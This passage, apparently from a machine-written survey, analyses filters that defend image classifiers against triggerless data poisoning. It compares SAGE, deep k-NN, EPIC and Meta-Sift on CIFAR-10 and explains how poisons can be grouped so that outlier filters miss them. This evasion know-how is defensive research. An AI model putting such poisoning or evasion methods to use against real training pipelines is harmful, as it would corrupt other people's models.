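Here $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between the features of images $i$ and $j$, and $g_j$ is 1 if image $j$ is a confirmed poison and 0 if it is clean. The scale $\tau$, which the extractor learned in training, sets how much extra weight the most similar images get in the vote. The filter removes image $i$ if its score is 0.5 or more. Checking all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images takes four minutes.

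For example, suppose there are only three verified images, and the image to be checked has these similarities to them:

| Verified image | $g_j$ | Similarity | Weight if $\tau=13$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned ship | 1 | 0.9 | $e^{11.7}\approx120{,}600$ |
| Clean ship | 0 | 0.6 | $e^{7.8}\approx2{,}400$ |
| Clean frog | 0 | 0.7 | $e^{9.1}\approx9{,}000$ |

The score is $120{,}600/132{,}000$, or about 0.91, so the filter removes the image. With $\tau=3.5$, the score would be 0.54. The paper's appendix gives both values of $\tau$, about 13 in one table and about 3.5 in another, for what appear to be the same settings.

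The difference matters more with 22 verified images, because the clean ones outnumber the poisons ten to one. Suppose an image has one similarity to both poisons and another, possibly different, similarity to all 20 clean images. The filter removes it only if its similarity to the poisons exceeds its similarity to the clean images by at least $\ln(10)/\tau$, which is 0.18 for a scale of $\tau = 13$ and 0.66 for $\tau = 3.5$.

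It is also not obvious why the filter can tell a poisoned ship from a clean one. The extractor learns to place images of the same class together, not to notice small pixel changes. A clean ship that is equally similar to the two poisoned ships and the two clean ones gets a score just under 0.5, so being even slightly more similar to the poisons could get it removed. Yet SAGE found more than 480 of the 500 poisons on average in every CIFAR-10 setting, without removing most of the clean ships. The pixel changes must therefore affect the extractor's features too, although the attacker never used that network. The paper doesn't explain this separation and cautions that it may not hold for other kinds of data, such as medical images.

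### Which verified images help most

The team also varied the verified set, testing against all three triggerless attacks with a pixel limit of 8/255. When the clean examples were balanced across the classes, the filter could find most of the other poisons from two confirmed ones, and it wrongly removed about 180 to 220 clean images. With randomly drawn clean examples, it needed about five confirmed poisons to find a similar number, and it removed about 1,500 to 2,200 clean images.

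A possible reason, based on the formula, is that if the verified set has no clean deer, a deer in the training data has no close match among the clean examples, and the poisons may get too much of the vote. Twenty images drawn at random from ten equal classes will usually miss at least one class, since each class has a 12% chance of being absent. Balancing the set takes little effort because the defender can see the labels.

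The figure of 180 to 220 may be too low. In the paper's main test, with the same pixel limit and apparently the same verified set, the filter removed roughly 350 to 500 clean images.

### Where the confirmed poisons would come from

The team made the poisons, so they knew which images to mark. A real defender has to find two poisons from the attack under way, which the annotator study suggests would be difficult. If 1% of the data is poisoned and annotators miss 86% of the poisons, they would have to inspect about 1,400 images to catch two. They would also flag about 130 clean images, and someone would then have to separate the two poisons from those.

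*SAGE* suggests that data forensics, incident response and expert inspection can supply confirmed examples of both kinds, but doesn't test any of these methods. A defender might find an image that no longer matches its published hash, though the same check would expose every other altered image that has a hash. Tracing a suspicious mistake back to the training data, as Hammoudeh and Lowd did, could also reveal some poisons. The attack has succeeded once by then, but SAGE could help find the remaining poisons before the defender retrains the model.

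SAGE removes no images without a confirmed poison, because every $g_j$ is then 0 and so every image gets a score of 0. The filter therefore can't protect against an attack that nobody has noticed. Poisons from an earlier attack might serve as a substitute, but the team did not test this.

Another untested risk is that the defender mistakes poisons for clean examples. If 500 of 5,000 ships are poisons and the defender picks two ships at random as the clean examples, there is an 18% chance that exactly one is a poison and a 1% chance that both are. If all the poisons are equally similar to one another, another poison can score at most 2/3 when one of the examples is a poison, which may still be enough to remove it. When both are, its score stays below 0.5 and the filter keeps it.

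### Attackers who know about SAGE

The paper discusses adaptive attacks but doesn't test any. An attacker could make the poisons less similar to the confirmed poisons or more similar to the clean examples. The paper argues that this is hard because the attacker has neither the extractor's weights nor the list of verified images, which the defender chooses after the attack. It makes no claim about an attacker who knows that list.

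Keeping the weights secret may not help much. CIFAR-100 and ResNet-18 are public, so an attacker could train a similar extractor in half an hour and use it as a surrogate. The list of verified images is harder to guess, but the attacker may not need it. The authors acknowledge that SAGE depends on the confirmed poisons resembling the others, and that an attacker could make the poisons more varied. They expect this to make each poison less effective, but have not measured by how much.

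## How the filters compare in the same tests

Teams that propose a filter usually test it in their own setting, so success rates from different papers are hard to compare. Three papers, from 2022, 2024 and 2026, each ran several filters on the same poisoned versions of CIFAR-10. In each comparison, the team's own filter ranked at or near the top. The papers' results differ sharply for some of the other filters, especially deep k-NN and EPIC.

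### Three comparisons

Yang and colleagues compared EPIC with three older filters on 100 datasets poisoned by gradient matching. Each dataset had 500 poisoned images, with each pixel value changed by at most 8/255, and the victims trained a ResNet-18 from scratch. Some of the defences were too slow for 200-epoch training, so the full comparison used 40 epochs.

De Gaspari and colleagues compared characteristic vectors with deep k-NN, Spectral Signatures and EPIC in transfer learning. They pretrained networks of four architectures on 4,800 CIFAR-10 images per class, then trained a new final layer on the poisons and 50 other images per class. The base class was ships, and the targets were 30 images of frogs. The poison budget was 14% of the training set, and the limit on pixel changes ranged from 10/255 to 30/255. They counted only attacks that had succeeded without a defence, so the undefended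 success rate is 100% by definition.

The *SAGE* team used 20 datasets for each attack and pixel limit, with 500 poisons in each set of 50,000 images. The victims trained only a final layer in the Feature Collision and Bullseye Polytope tests, and a whole ResNet-18 for 200 epochs in the gradient matching tests. SAGE started with 22 verified images, two of them poisons, while deep k-NN and EPIC started with none. Meta-Sift normally selects a small clean set, but here the team discarded the 1,000 images it ranked lowest and kept the rest.

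Each cell in this table gives the attack success rate, then the test accuracy.

| Defence | Yang and colleagues: gradient matching, from scratch, 8/255 | De Gaspari and colleagues: Bullseye Polytope, transfer | *SAGE*: Bullseye Polytope, transfer, 16/255 | *SAGE*: gradient matching, from scratch, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25%, 92.48% | 100%, 89.45% | 100%, 94.58% | 95%, 94.86% |
| Deep k-NN | 21%, 91.86% | 95.56%, 87.06% | 0%, 93.89% | 10%, 90.07% |
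| Spectral Signatures | 17%, 90.13% | 74.44%, 65.14% | – | – |
| Activation Clustering | 9%, 84.20% | – | – | – |
| EPIC | 2.7%, 90.92% | 0%, 72.08% | 15%, 94.55% | 5%, 87.94% |
| Characteristic vectors | – | 5.56%, 89.38% | – | – |
| Meta-Sift | – | – | 35%, 92.42% | 40%, 89.52% |
| Confusion Training | – | – | 70%, 93.34% | 15%, 90.51% |
| SAGE | – | – | 0%, 93.75% | 5%, 89.86% |

All results are for ResNet-18. The EPIC results in the first two columns are for EPIC-0.1, and 89.45% is the accuracy of a model trained only on clean images.

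Spectral Signatures did better in the 200-epoch runs by Yang and colleagues than in the 40-epoch runs shown here. It reduced the attack success rate from 45% to 10%, with an accuracy of 92.99%. EPIC-0.1 stopped more of the attacks but had slightly lower accuracy. The whole run took 3 hours 22 minutes with Spectral Signatures, 1 hour 50 minutes with EPIC-0.1 and 1 hour 18 minutes without a defence. Deep k-NN was the slowest filter and increased the time for a 40-epoch run from 15 minutes to 2 hours 25 minutes.

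### When poisons outnumber the clean images

Deep k-NN removes a sample if most of its neighbours have a different label. In the 2022 comparison, it lowered the attack success rate only from 25% to 21%, a difference of four attacks in 100 that could be chance. In 2024, it barely reduced Bullseye Polytope's success rate on ResNet-18, but in 2026 it reduced the success rates of all three attacks to between 0% and 20% at every pixel limit.

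The poison budget can explain much of the 2024 failure. Fourteen percent of a 500-image training set is 70 poisons, or about 81 if the poisons are added to the 500 images and count towards the total. In the paper's threat model, the attacker alters existing images, but the training set had only 50 ships, so at least some of the poisons must have been extra images. There were only 50 frogs, and deep k-NN can fail for any $k$ when the poisons among the frogs outnumber the frogs. In the other two comparisons, the target's class had about ten times as many images as there were poisons.

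De Gaspari and colleagues also varied the number of poisons. They pretrained a network on CINIC-10, a larger collection with the same ten classes, and kept the pixel limit at 20/255. Deep k-NN generally worked when there were few poisons but quickly failed as their number rose.

Deep k-NN's results varied widely even at the same 14% budget, so the budget explains only part of the difference. Against this filter, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 98.89% of attacks on ResNet-50, 39.75% on DenseNet-121 and 30.00% on MobileNetV2, while Feature Collision succeeded in only 15.99% on ResNet-18. The vote depends on how many poisons reach the frogs' part of feature space. If only 35 of the 70 do, the 50 frogs can outvote them. In the team's plots, many Feature Collision poisons stayed among the clean ships, which may be why deep k-NN stopped most of those attacks.

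Deep k-NN can also fail when poisons are a small minority. In *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021) tested it against Bullseye Polytope in transfer learning, with 500 poisons in CIFAR-10 and pixel changes limited to 16/255. The attack still succeeded in 75% of 20 trials. It never succeeded in the *SAGE* test, which used the same attack, network, budget and pixel limit, and the difference is far too large to be chance.

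One likely reason is the choice of $k$. *SAGE* set $k$ to 5,000, the size of a class. Geiping and colleagues gave the filter the true number of poisons and an overestimation factor of two, which suggests that $k$ was 1,000. At that value, the 500 poisons could supply about half the votes, and two clean ships among a poison's neighbours could tip the vote to "ship". With $k=5{,}000$, the poisons can supply only a tenth of the votes.

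Spectral Signatures, which removes the images that lie furthest along a class's main direction of variation, has a similar problem with large poison budgets. Geiping and colleagues found that it stopped all 20 Bullseye Polytope attacks, with an accuracy of 92.09% compared with 91.97% without a defence. In the 2024 test, 74.44% of attacks still succeeded and accuracy fell to 65.14%. The poisons outnumbered the clean ships, so they pulled the class average towards themselves and the clean ships could look like the outliers. The usual rule would have removed 105 images from each class (1.5 times the 70 poisons), but classes without poisons had only 50 images. The test must have removed fewer, but the paper doesn't report how many.

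None of this explains the gradient matching results. In both the 2022 and 2026 tests, the poisons were a small minority and deep k-NN caught few of them, yet the filter made almost no difference to the attack in one test and nearly stopped it in the other.

### EPIC on a small training set

EPIC, which removes samples with isolated gradients during training, had an accuracy of about 94.8% in its developers' transfer learning test. De Gaspari and colleagues got between 70% and 74% for the milder versions, EPIC-0.1 and EPIC-0.2. For EPIC-0.3, accuracy was between 16% and 33%, depending on the attack and the optimiser. When De Gaspari's team repeated the tests with the optimiser EPIC's developers had used, accuracy for the milder versions rose by at most about three percentage points.

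They attribute the difference to the training data. Yang and colleagues trained the final layer on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, the same images on which the network had been pretrained. The features already separated those images well, and the final layer needed far fewer of them. The *SAGE* results fit this explanation. EPIC removed about 9,200 of 50,000 images in the transfer learning tests, but accuracy hardly changed. An average of about 4,100 images per class remained.

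EPIC could empty a class of only 50 images. In its own transfer learning tests, it ran after every epoch. If it ran that often in the 60-epoch runs of the 2024 test, after a ten-epoch warm-up, removing one image per class each time would eventually empty every class. A model that lost two of the ten classes but kept its usual accuracy on the rest would score $0.8\times89.45\%\approx71.6\%$, which is close to the measured figures. That EPIC emptied classes is only a guess, since the paper doesn't report how many images it removed from each. If the lost classes included ships, the model couldn't label a frog as a ship, and the attack success rate of 0% would be little evidence that EPIC had found the poisons.

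Accuracy also dropped when the pretraining data came from CINIC-10. It was about 70% with EPIC-0.1 against Bullseye Polytope, compared with 87.83% for clean training. EPIC therefore seems unsuitable for transfer learning with a few dozen images per class, even though it barely reduces accuracy with thousands.

### Catching poisons and stopping attacks

A filter can stop an attack even if it misses most of the poisons, and some attacks can succeed even when it finds most of them. *SAGE* reports how many images each filter removed and how many of those were poisons, so detection can be compared with protection. The next table uses the results at a pixel limit of 16/255 and adds the number of poisons that removing the same number of images at random would catch on average.

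| Attack and filter | Images removed | Poisons caught, of 500 | Expected at random | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullseye Polytope, no defence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| SAGE | 831.6 | 495.5 | 8.3 | 0% |
| Deep k-NN | 363.2 | 175.6 | 3.6 | 0% |
| Meta-Sift | 1,000 | 84.4 | 10.0 | 35% |
| EPIC | 9,237.0 | 480.7 | 92.4 | 15% |
| Gradient matching, no defence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 95% |
| SAGE | 896.9 | 480.4 | 9.0 | 5% |
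| Deep k-NN | 225.3 | 39.0 | 2.3 | 10% |
| Meta-Sift | 1,000 | 50.6 | 10.0 | 40% |
| EPIC | 20,174.2 | 59.5 | 201.7 | 5% |

Against gradient matching, EPIC removed 40.3% of the data but only 11.9% of the poisons. Random removal would have caught more than three times as many, so EPIC was clearly worse than chance at detecting poisons in general in this test. The remaining 29,826 images included about 440 poisons, which raised the share of poisons from 1% to almost 1.5%. The attack's success rate nevertheless fell from 95% to 5%.

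This is possible if only a few poisons matter. Yang and colleagues found only about 40 effective poisons among 500 for gradient matching, and the 59.5 that EPIC caught could include all of them. EPIC is meant to remove only effective poisons, so a low count is not surprising. But the *SAGE* team didn't check which poisons were effective, so the result can't confirm that explanation.

Deep k-NN caught 39 poisons, about 17 times as many as random removal would. If those were the poisons that made the attack work, that would explain why attack success fell to 10%. But at a limit of 8/255, the filter caught only 19 of 500 poisons, and attack success still fell from 75% to 10%. In the 2022 comparison, which used the same attack and limit, deep k-NN stopped only about one in six of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

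In transfer learning, EPIC caught an average of 480.7 of the 500 Bullseye Polytope poisons, more than five times the number expected by chance. Three of the 20 attacks still succeeded against it, while none succeeded against deep k-NN, which caught only 175.6 poisons on average. EPIC removes samples gradually, so the poisons affect the early part of training, which may explain some of the difference. EPIC may also have failed on a few datasets. The standard deviation of its count was 69, which is large for an average so close to the maximum, so it must have missed many poisons in at least one of the 20 datasets.

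### A possible difference in training

Accuracy fell surprisingly far in the *SAGE* tests, which raises doubts about how much of the protection came from the filters. In the gradient matching test at 16/255, deep k-NN removed less than 0.5% of the images, but accuracy fell from 94.86% to 90.07%. At 8/255, it removed 205 images, and accuracy fell by 5.1 percentage points. The standard deviations were at most 1.2 points, so ordinary variation between runs does not explain these drops. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, deep k-NN reduced accuracy by only 0.6 points.

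The accuracy losses in the *SAGE* tests don't match the amount of data removed, either. SAGE, deep k-NN, Meta-Sift and Confusion Training all had accuracies near 90% against gradient matching, although the first three removed between 0.4% and 2% of the data. On TinyImageNet, accuracy fell from 61.53% to 55.84% when deep k-NN removed 220 of 100,000 images, but rose slightly to 61.69% when SAGE removed 187. The small difference in the number of images removed is unlikely to explain a gap of almost six points.

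In the paper's backdoor tests, the team trained every model from scratch with one fixed recipe. After SAGE filtering, accuracy fell by at most 0.5 points for three of the four backdoor attacks and by 2.4 points for the fourth. Filtering alone therefore doesn't usually lower accuracy by five points, even when the victim trains from scratch.

The simplest explanation is that the team trained the defended and undefended models differently in the triggerless tests. The paper describes how the team trained models after filtering and says that the team followed the benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues for the attacks and their evaluation. It doesn't state that the undefended models were trained the same way. The recipe for filtered data gives the optimiser, learning rate, batch size and number of epochs but, unlike the backdoor recipe, doesn't mention lowering the learning rate during training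 or augmenting the images. Leaving out either step could lower accuracy by several points, but the team may have included both without mentioning them.

A change in training could also weaken the attack. Geiping and colleagues warn that new augmentations, learning rates or optimiser settings can make an attacker's pixel changes wrong for the victim's model, because the attacker computed them on a surrogate trained differently. In Yang and colleagues' tests, shorter training alone nearly halved gradient matching's success rate, and accuracy fell by only about half as much as in the *SAGE* tests.

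Meta-Sift's results give a rough idea of how much the training difference might matter. Meta-Sift missed about 90% of the gradient matching poisons at 16/255, but the attack's success rate still fell from 95% to 40%. If its removals had little effect and its models had the same training as the other defended models, the training difference alone caused most of that drop. Deep k-NN's filtering would then have reduced the success rate only from about 40% to 10%, and EPIC's from about 40% to 5%. The true reductions could be larger, because the few poisons that Meta-Sift caught may have included effective ones.

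By the same reasoning, EPIC's loss of accuracy looks smaller. In that test, its model was 6.9 points less accurate than the undefended model but only about two points less accurate than the other filtered models, even though EPIC removed 40% of the data.

The doubt is smaller for transfer learning. With Meta-Sift, accuracy in the Feature Collision tests fell by about two points, but the attack succeeded as often as it did without a defence, at 15%, 25% and 35% for the three pixel limits. Any difference in training evidently gave no protection against Feature Collision.

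### What random removal would show

The team could settle most of these questions by removing as many randomly chosen images from each poisoned dataset as the filter did, training a model with the same recipe, and comparing the attack success rates. Peri and colleagues had tested random removal against Convex Polytope, but none of the three comparisons reports this control.

For deep k-NN at 16/255, the control would remove 225 random images, including two poisons on average. If gradient matching still succeeded about 95% of the time, removing the 39 poisons that the filter caught must have mattered. If it succeeded only 10% of the time, the filter probably made no difference, and the training recipe would explain the result.

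The control for EPIC would remove about 20,174 images at random, at the same points in training as EPIC does. It would leave about 298 poisons, fewer than EPIC left, but they would still make up 1% of the data. If the attacks still succeeded often, that would show that the choice of images matters, whereas a low success rate would show that EPIC could work just by discarding data. Discarding data is probably not enough, since the ImageNet attacks in *Witches' Brew* survived the random loss of half the data. But those images were larger, and the victims removed the data before training.

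Another useful test would be to remove only the poisons that a filter caught and put back the clean images it had removed. If the attack still failed, the loss of clean images could not be the reason.

### What 20 attacks can show

The *SAGE* success rates also have wide margins of error, because each comes from 20 attacks. One success in 20 is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 25%. For two successes, it runs from about 1% to 32%, and for none, it goes up to 17%. Twenty attacks are therefore too few to show whether SAGE or EPIC, both at 5%, is better than deep k-NN, at 10%, although SAGE caught 12 times as many poisons as deep k-NN.

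The TinyImageNet results are even harder to interpret, because the undefended attack succeeded only six times in 20. SAGE reduced this to two, but a difference at least that large would occur in about a quarter of such tests if the filter did nothing. With Meta-Sift, the attack succeeded ten times in 20, and chance could easily explain that increase too. EPIC left the success rate at 30%, whereas Yang and colleagues had reported that it reduced the rate from 40% to 0% on ten datasets. The two findings might still be consistent, because a defence that lets 20% of attacks succeed would stop all of ten attacks about 11% of the time.

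The difference between the undefended rates is harder to explain by chance. Gradient matching succeeded in 15 of the 20 *SAGE* trials at 8/255 (75%) but in only 45% of Yang and colleagues' 100 datasets, although the victim models were almost equally accurate. If the true rate were 45%, 20 trials would produce 15 or more successes less than 1% of the time. The *SAGE* trials may have used easier targets or base images.

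The 2024 rates are more precise. The ResNet-18 figures for Bullseye Polytope match whole numbers of successes out of 90, which suggests 30 targets at each of three pixel limits. Deep k-NN's 95.56% would be 86 successes, and the 5.56% for characteristic vectors would be five. But tests of the same frog at three pixel limits are not independent, and all 90 attacks used frogs and ships, so the result may not carry over to other classes.

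### Defences that keep all the data

Filters may discard useful images. Other defences keep the whole training set and change how the model learns from it, and some of these appear in the same tests as the filters.

Differentially private training limits how much any single sample can affect the model. At each step, the defender shortens gradients that exceed a set length and adds random noise, which also protects the privacy of people in the data. Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, found that shortening the gradients works better against one poison than against several. In one test on shopping records, a multi-poison attack still succeeded more than 94% of the time when gradients were shortened, although the attacker needed 5.4 poisons on average instead of 1.1. Adding enough noise reduced success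 to about 7% but made the model much less accurate. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, private training reduced the success of gradient matching from 25% to 2% and took only one extra minute, but accuracy fell from 92.48% to 70.34%. In 200-epoch training, success again fell to 2%, with an accuracy of 80.71%. Geiping and colleagues tested private training against Bullseye Polytope in transfer learning. The attack always succeeded at the two lower noise levels. At the highest, it still succeeded in 85% of trials, and accuracy was down to 69.78%.

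Adversarial poisoning, which Geiping and colleagues proposed, trains the model on fresh poisons that the defender makes. At each step, the defender splits the batch at random into images to poison and stand-in targets, runs five rounds of gradient matching against the current model, and trains on all the images with their original labels. The model learns to classify targets correctly despite the poisons. Poisoning a larger share of each batch gives more protection but lowers accuracy. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, a 50% share reduced gradient matching's success rate from 25% to 1% with an accuracy of 90.67%, about as good as EPIC-0.1. But training took 2 hours 2 minutes, compared with 22 minutes for EPIC-0.1 and 15 without a defence. At 16/255, the 50% share and EPIC-0.1 both left a success rate of 10%. In transfer learning, Bullseye Polytope still succeeded 70% of the time against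 a 50% share. A 75% share reduced this to 10%, with an accuracy of 88.64% instead of 91.97%. The defence can also help people who download a pretrained network. When the network's publisher had used adversarial poisoning and the victim trained the final layer in the ordinary way, the attack succeeded 20% of the time.

Adding noise to the training images is meant to mask the attacker's pixel changes. Plain random noise does little. When Geiping and colleagues shifted every colour value up or down by 16/255, Bullseye Polytope still succeeded in 90% of trials, and accuracy fell by 1.5 points. *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* (2022) observes that poisons create small regions where the loss is high and changes sharply. Its defence therefore combines random noise with noise optimised for each image to be as strong as possible without changing the model's prediction. The defender can compute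 the optimised noise with one architecture and use it to protect another. Image purification has the same aim, but uses a generative model to redraw each image without the fine changes an attacker may have added. None of the three comparisons includes optimised noise or image purification, so their success rates can't be compared with those of the filters.

An ensemble can guarantee that a limited number of poisons won't change its answer. In Deep Partition Aggregation (Levine and Feizi, 2020), the defender divides the training set into separate parts, trains one model on each, and takes a majority vote. Each altered image can affect only one model, so $P$ poisons can change at most $P$ votes. Each changed vote can reduce the winning label's lead by two, so the answer is certain to stay the same if the lead is greater than $2P$. For 500 poisons, the lead would have to exceed 1,000 votes,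 which would require more than 1,000 models, each trained on fewer than 50 CIFAR-10 images. With 20 models, each would have 2,500 images, but the guarantee would cover at most nine poisons even if all the models agreed. Schwarzschild and colleagues got 60% accuracy from a single network trained from scratch on that many images, although a vote among 20 would probably do better. Training all the models takes about as long as training one on the full dataset, since each uses only its own part, but classifying an image requires running all of them.

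## How far poisons can hide from outlier filters

The poisons in those comparisons were made without regard to the filters. An attacker who knows the filter can limit the search to poisons that pass it, so the defender needs to know how much damage those could still do. Two papers from 2017 and 2018 measured this for attacks on overall accuracy, mostly in linear models. The evidence for triggerless attacks on deep networks is more indirect.

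### A limit on the damage

A filter that stops every known attack may still fail against a new one. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore looked for an upper limit on the damage that any attack could do despite a given filter. Their attacker knows the clean data and the defence, and adds samples with any features and labels. The defender discards every sample outside an allowed region $\mathcal F$, such as the set of points that pass both the sphere and slab filters, and trains a linear classifier on the rest.

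They used the hinge loss, which for a sample with score $s$ is $\max(0,1-s)$ if the label is "ship" and $\max(0,1+s)$ if the label is "frog". A misclassified sample has a loss of at least 1, so the error rate can't be higher than the average loss.

Let $D_c$ be the $n$ clean samples and $D_p$ the poisons, of which there are $rn$. The worst case is

$$M=\max_{D_p\subseteq\mathcal F}\;\min_{\theta}\;\frac1n\sum_{z\in D_c\cup D_p}L(\theta,z)$$

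This is a minimax problem: the attacker picks the poisons that make the loss as high as possible, and training then finds the weights that make it as low as possible. Any choice of weights $\theta$ gives an upper limit on $M$:

$$M\le\frac1n\sum_{z\in D_c}L(\theta,z)+r\,\max_{z\in\mathcal F}L(\theta,z)$$

The limit holds because training can't end with a higher total loss than $\theta$ has, and no poison can add more to that total than the sample in $\mathcal F$ with the highest loss under $\theta$. The team searched for the weights that give the lowest limit. The search also produced a set of poisons, so they could compare the limit with the damage from an attack using those poisons.

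For example, suppose all the ships have the features $(1,0)$, all the frogs have $(-1,0)$, and the filter keeps everything within a distance of 2 from its class centre. With weights $(1,0)$, the clean samples have no loss. The filter keeps samples with a loss of at most 2, such as a frog labelled "ship". If the attacker adds 3% poisons, the limit is $0.03\times2=0.06$, so no attack can push the error rate above 6%.

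Now suppose the centres are 0.2 apart, at $(0.1,0)$ and $(-0.1,0)$, with the same filter. The weights have to be $(10,0)$ to give the clean samples no loss, and the worst sample the filter allows then has a loss of 20. The limit rises to 0.6, and no other weights give a lower limit. A guarantee of at most 60% errors is useless, because random guessing is wrong half the time.

This difference explains the results on real data. The handwritten 1s and 7s, like the dogs and fish, are far apart compared with the size of the region the filters allow. Even with 30% poisons, the guaranteed limits on the error rate were 7% and 10%. The many irrelevant word features in the IMDB film reviews enlarge the allowed region without moving the two classes further apart. For text, the limit was also well above the damage from the attacks the team found, partly because word counts must be whole numbers, which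 the limit ignores.

The guarantee holds only if the loss on the training data is close to the loss on new data, the filter doesn't remove clean samples that matter much to the model, and the poisons can't shift the filter's boundaries. When the filters computed the class centres from data with 30% poisons, an attack raised the error rate for dogs and fish to 22%, more than twice the guaranteed limit. The loss must also be convex, meaning that training can't get stuck in a local minimum. Deep networks don't meet this condition.

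### Attacks that passed five filters

Koh and colleagues then designed attacks to get past five filters: the sphere, slab and loss filters, one based on the distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour, and one based on singular value decomposition (SVD). The SVD filter finds the main directions in which the data vary and removes samples that lie far outside them. The attacker could add 3% poisons, and each filter removed 5% of each class, which was more samples than the attacker had added.

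The team tested the filters one at a time on linear classifiers and counted an attack as successful only if it caused substantial errors against every filter. The last column gives the highest error rate that any of their attacks achieved against the filter that best resisted it.

| Dataset | Training samples | Features | Error without poisons | Error with 3% poisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails, spam or not | 4,137 | 5,116 | 2.9% | 23.7% |
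| IMDB film reviews | 25,000 | 89,527 | 11.9% | 29.2% |
| Dogs and fish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 1.3% | about 8% |
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 13,007 | 784 | 0.7% | almost unchanged |
| All ten handwritten digits | 60,000 | 784 | 7.5% | 13.7% |

The filters worked against attacks that weren't designed to evade them. On the Enron emails, the loss filter limited an earlier attack to an error rate of 10.0%, but an improved version that also kept the poisons' loss low caused an error rate more than twice as high.

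### Why the filters missed the poisons

Poisons that are close together can look normal to outlier filters. If six poisons share the same position, each has a distance of zero to its fifth-nearest neighbour, however far they all are from the clean data. A tight group can also create one of the main directions that the SVD filter treats as normal. A model also tends to fit a group more closely than a single stray sample, which lowers the group's loss.

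Spectral Signatures removes the samples that lie furthest along the main direction, which is the opposite of what the SVD filter does. Poisons that avoid one filter by grouping together may therefore be easier to find with the other.

Grouping poisons together need not weaken the attack. Koh and colleagues proved that, for two common types of linear classifier with two classes, an attacker can replace any set of scattered poisons with copies of two samples, one per class, and still produce the same model. This takes no more poisons than the original set. The proof assumes that the allowed region is convex (has no dents or holes) and stays fixed. Removing exact duplicates wouldn't prevent grouping, because the attacker could use near-copies instead.

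Poisons can also hide because the defender fits the filter to data that already contains them. The effect depends on the filter and the number of poisons. With 3% poisons, the class centres hardly move, and attacks on the Enron emails that took this shift into account raised the error rate by only a few more percentage points than attacks that didn't. With 30% poisons, taking the shift into account increased the damage on the 1s and 7s from 1.1 to 7.5 points.

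The loss filter is more vulnerable because the model that scores the samples has also trained on the poisons. But to keep the poisons' loss low, the attacker has to predict that model well. When the defender stopped training after one pass through the data, or used a different loss function, the loss filter greatly reduced the damage from all three attacks. The attacks still worked against the other four filters.

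Müller, Roschmann and Böttinger (2021) use much the same signal in a later filter, described in *Defending Against Adversarial Denial-of-Service Data Poisoning Attacks*. They train a small network on the suspect data, remove the samples to whose labels the network assigns very low probability, and repeat. They report that the filter reliably finds poisons from two existing attacks that aim to lower overall accuracy. Neither attack was designed to keep the poisons' loss low, so the tests don't address the weakness that Koh and colleagues had found.

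### What carries over to a single target

The guarantee by Steinhardt and colleagues offers little protection against a triggerless attack because it limits only the average error. A 7% limit on the 2,163 test images of 1s and 7s allows about 151 mistakes, and a triggerless attacker needs only one. The guarantee assumes a convex loss, which the final layer usually has in transfer learning, but the limit would still apply only to the average error.

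Koh and colleagues note that changing one prediction takes less control over the training data than raising the overall error rate, so the triggerless attacker's task is easier in this respect. Two of the paper's three attacks could also target chosen test inputs without modification, although its experiments measured only overall error.

However, their attacker could choose each poison's features and label freely, while a triggerless attacker must keep the correct labels and make only small changes to real photographs. Attacks that changed only labels did much less damage in their tests, so control over the features seems to matter a great deal. The proof about two samples also doesn't cover deep networks, and a photograph with the required features may not exist within the pixel limit.

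Deep k-NN and EPIC are also vulnerable to grouped poisons. Deep k-NN fails when the poisons around the target outnumber the clean images there. In the earlier example with six images, EPIC removed the poison F because no other image had a similar gradient. A second poison with the same gradient as F would form a cluster with it, and EPIC would keep both.

### Does hiding weaken a poison?

Triggerless poisons probably can't hide completely from outlier filters. To affect the target, they have to pull the model in the same direction as training on the mislabelled target would, and ordinary ship images don't do that. De Gaspari and colleagues found that the poisons that looked like clean ship images were the ones that had failed.

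The two-feature example shows how hiding could reduce a poison's strength. The target is at $(-0.5,1)$ and has a score of $-0.5$. A poison with the same features raises the score by 0.78 in one training step, enough to change the label. If a sphere filter removes every point more than 1 unit from the ship centre at $(1,0)$, a poison at $(0.4,0.8)$ just passes, but it raises the score by only 0.24. Three such poisons would change the label if their effects added up, so the attacker could compensate by using more poisons.

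*SAGE* ran the same attacks with three pixel limits, which allows a rough test of this argument. A tighter limit should make poisons weaker and harder to find. Each cell gives the attack success rate without a defence, then the average number of poisons, out of 500, that deep k-NN caught.

| Attack | 8/255 | 16/255 | 22/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Collision | 15%, 34.0 | 25%, 85.4 | 35%, 115.2 |
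| Gradient matching | 75%, 19.0 | 95%, 39.0 | 100%, 56.4 |
| Bullseye Polytope | 100%, 64.5 | 100%, 175.6 | 95%, 219.2 |

As the limit tightened, deep k-NN caught fewer Feature Collision and gradient matching poisons and both attacks succeeded less often, which fits the argument. But Bullseye Polytope was as successful at 8/255 as at the looser limits, and deep k-NN caught less than a third as many of its poisons as at 22/255. After filtering, the attack succeeded in four of 20 trials at 8/255, none at 16/255 and two at 22/255, but these differences could be due to chance. The number of poisons caught varied widely between datasets. Meta-Sift also caught fewer Bullseye Polytope poisons as the limit tightened, but EPIC caught between 426 and 481 at all three limits, with the fewest at the loosest.

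Whether a poison is hidden also depends on what the filter measures. Geiping and colleagues' gradient matching poisons looked much like clean images in feature space but still worked, because only their combined gradient has to resemble the target's. With hundreds of poisons, each can contribute a little in the direction of the target's gradient, and their differences in other directions can partly cancel.

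Of the attacks described so far, Bullseye Polytope comes closest to spreading its effect over many weak poisons. Yang and colleagues estimate that it needs about 450 of 500 poisons, which suggests that removing some of them would easily disrupt such an attack. On TinyImageNet, SAGE caught only 126 of 250 Bullseye Polytope poisons on average, but the attack succeeded less often. The SAGE team suggests that the attack depends on keeping a large enough share of its poisons. This is plausible, although the drop in success could be chance.

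An attacker could add spare poisons to replace those a filter removes, but would then need to control more of the dataset. Researchers could test this trade-off directly by capping each poison's outlier score and measuring how many poisons the attack needs as they lower the cap. Limits on pixel changes are a poor substitute because they don't directly limit the outlier score.

### Tests by attackers who know the filter

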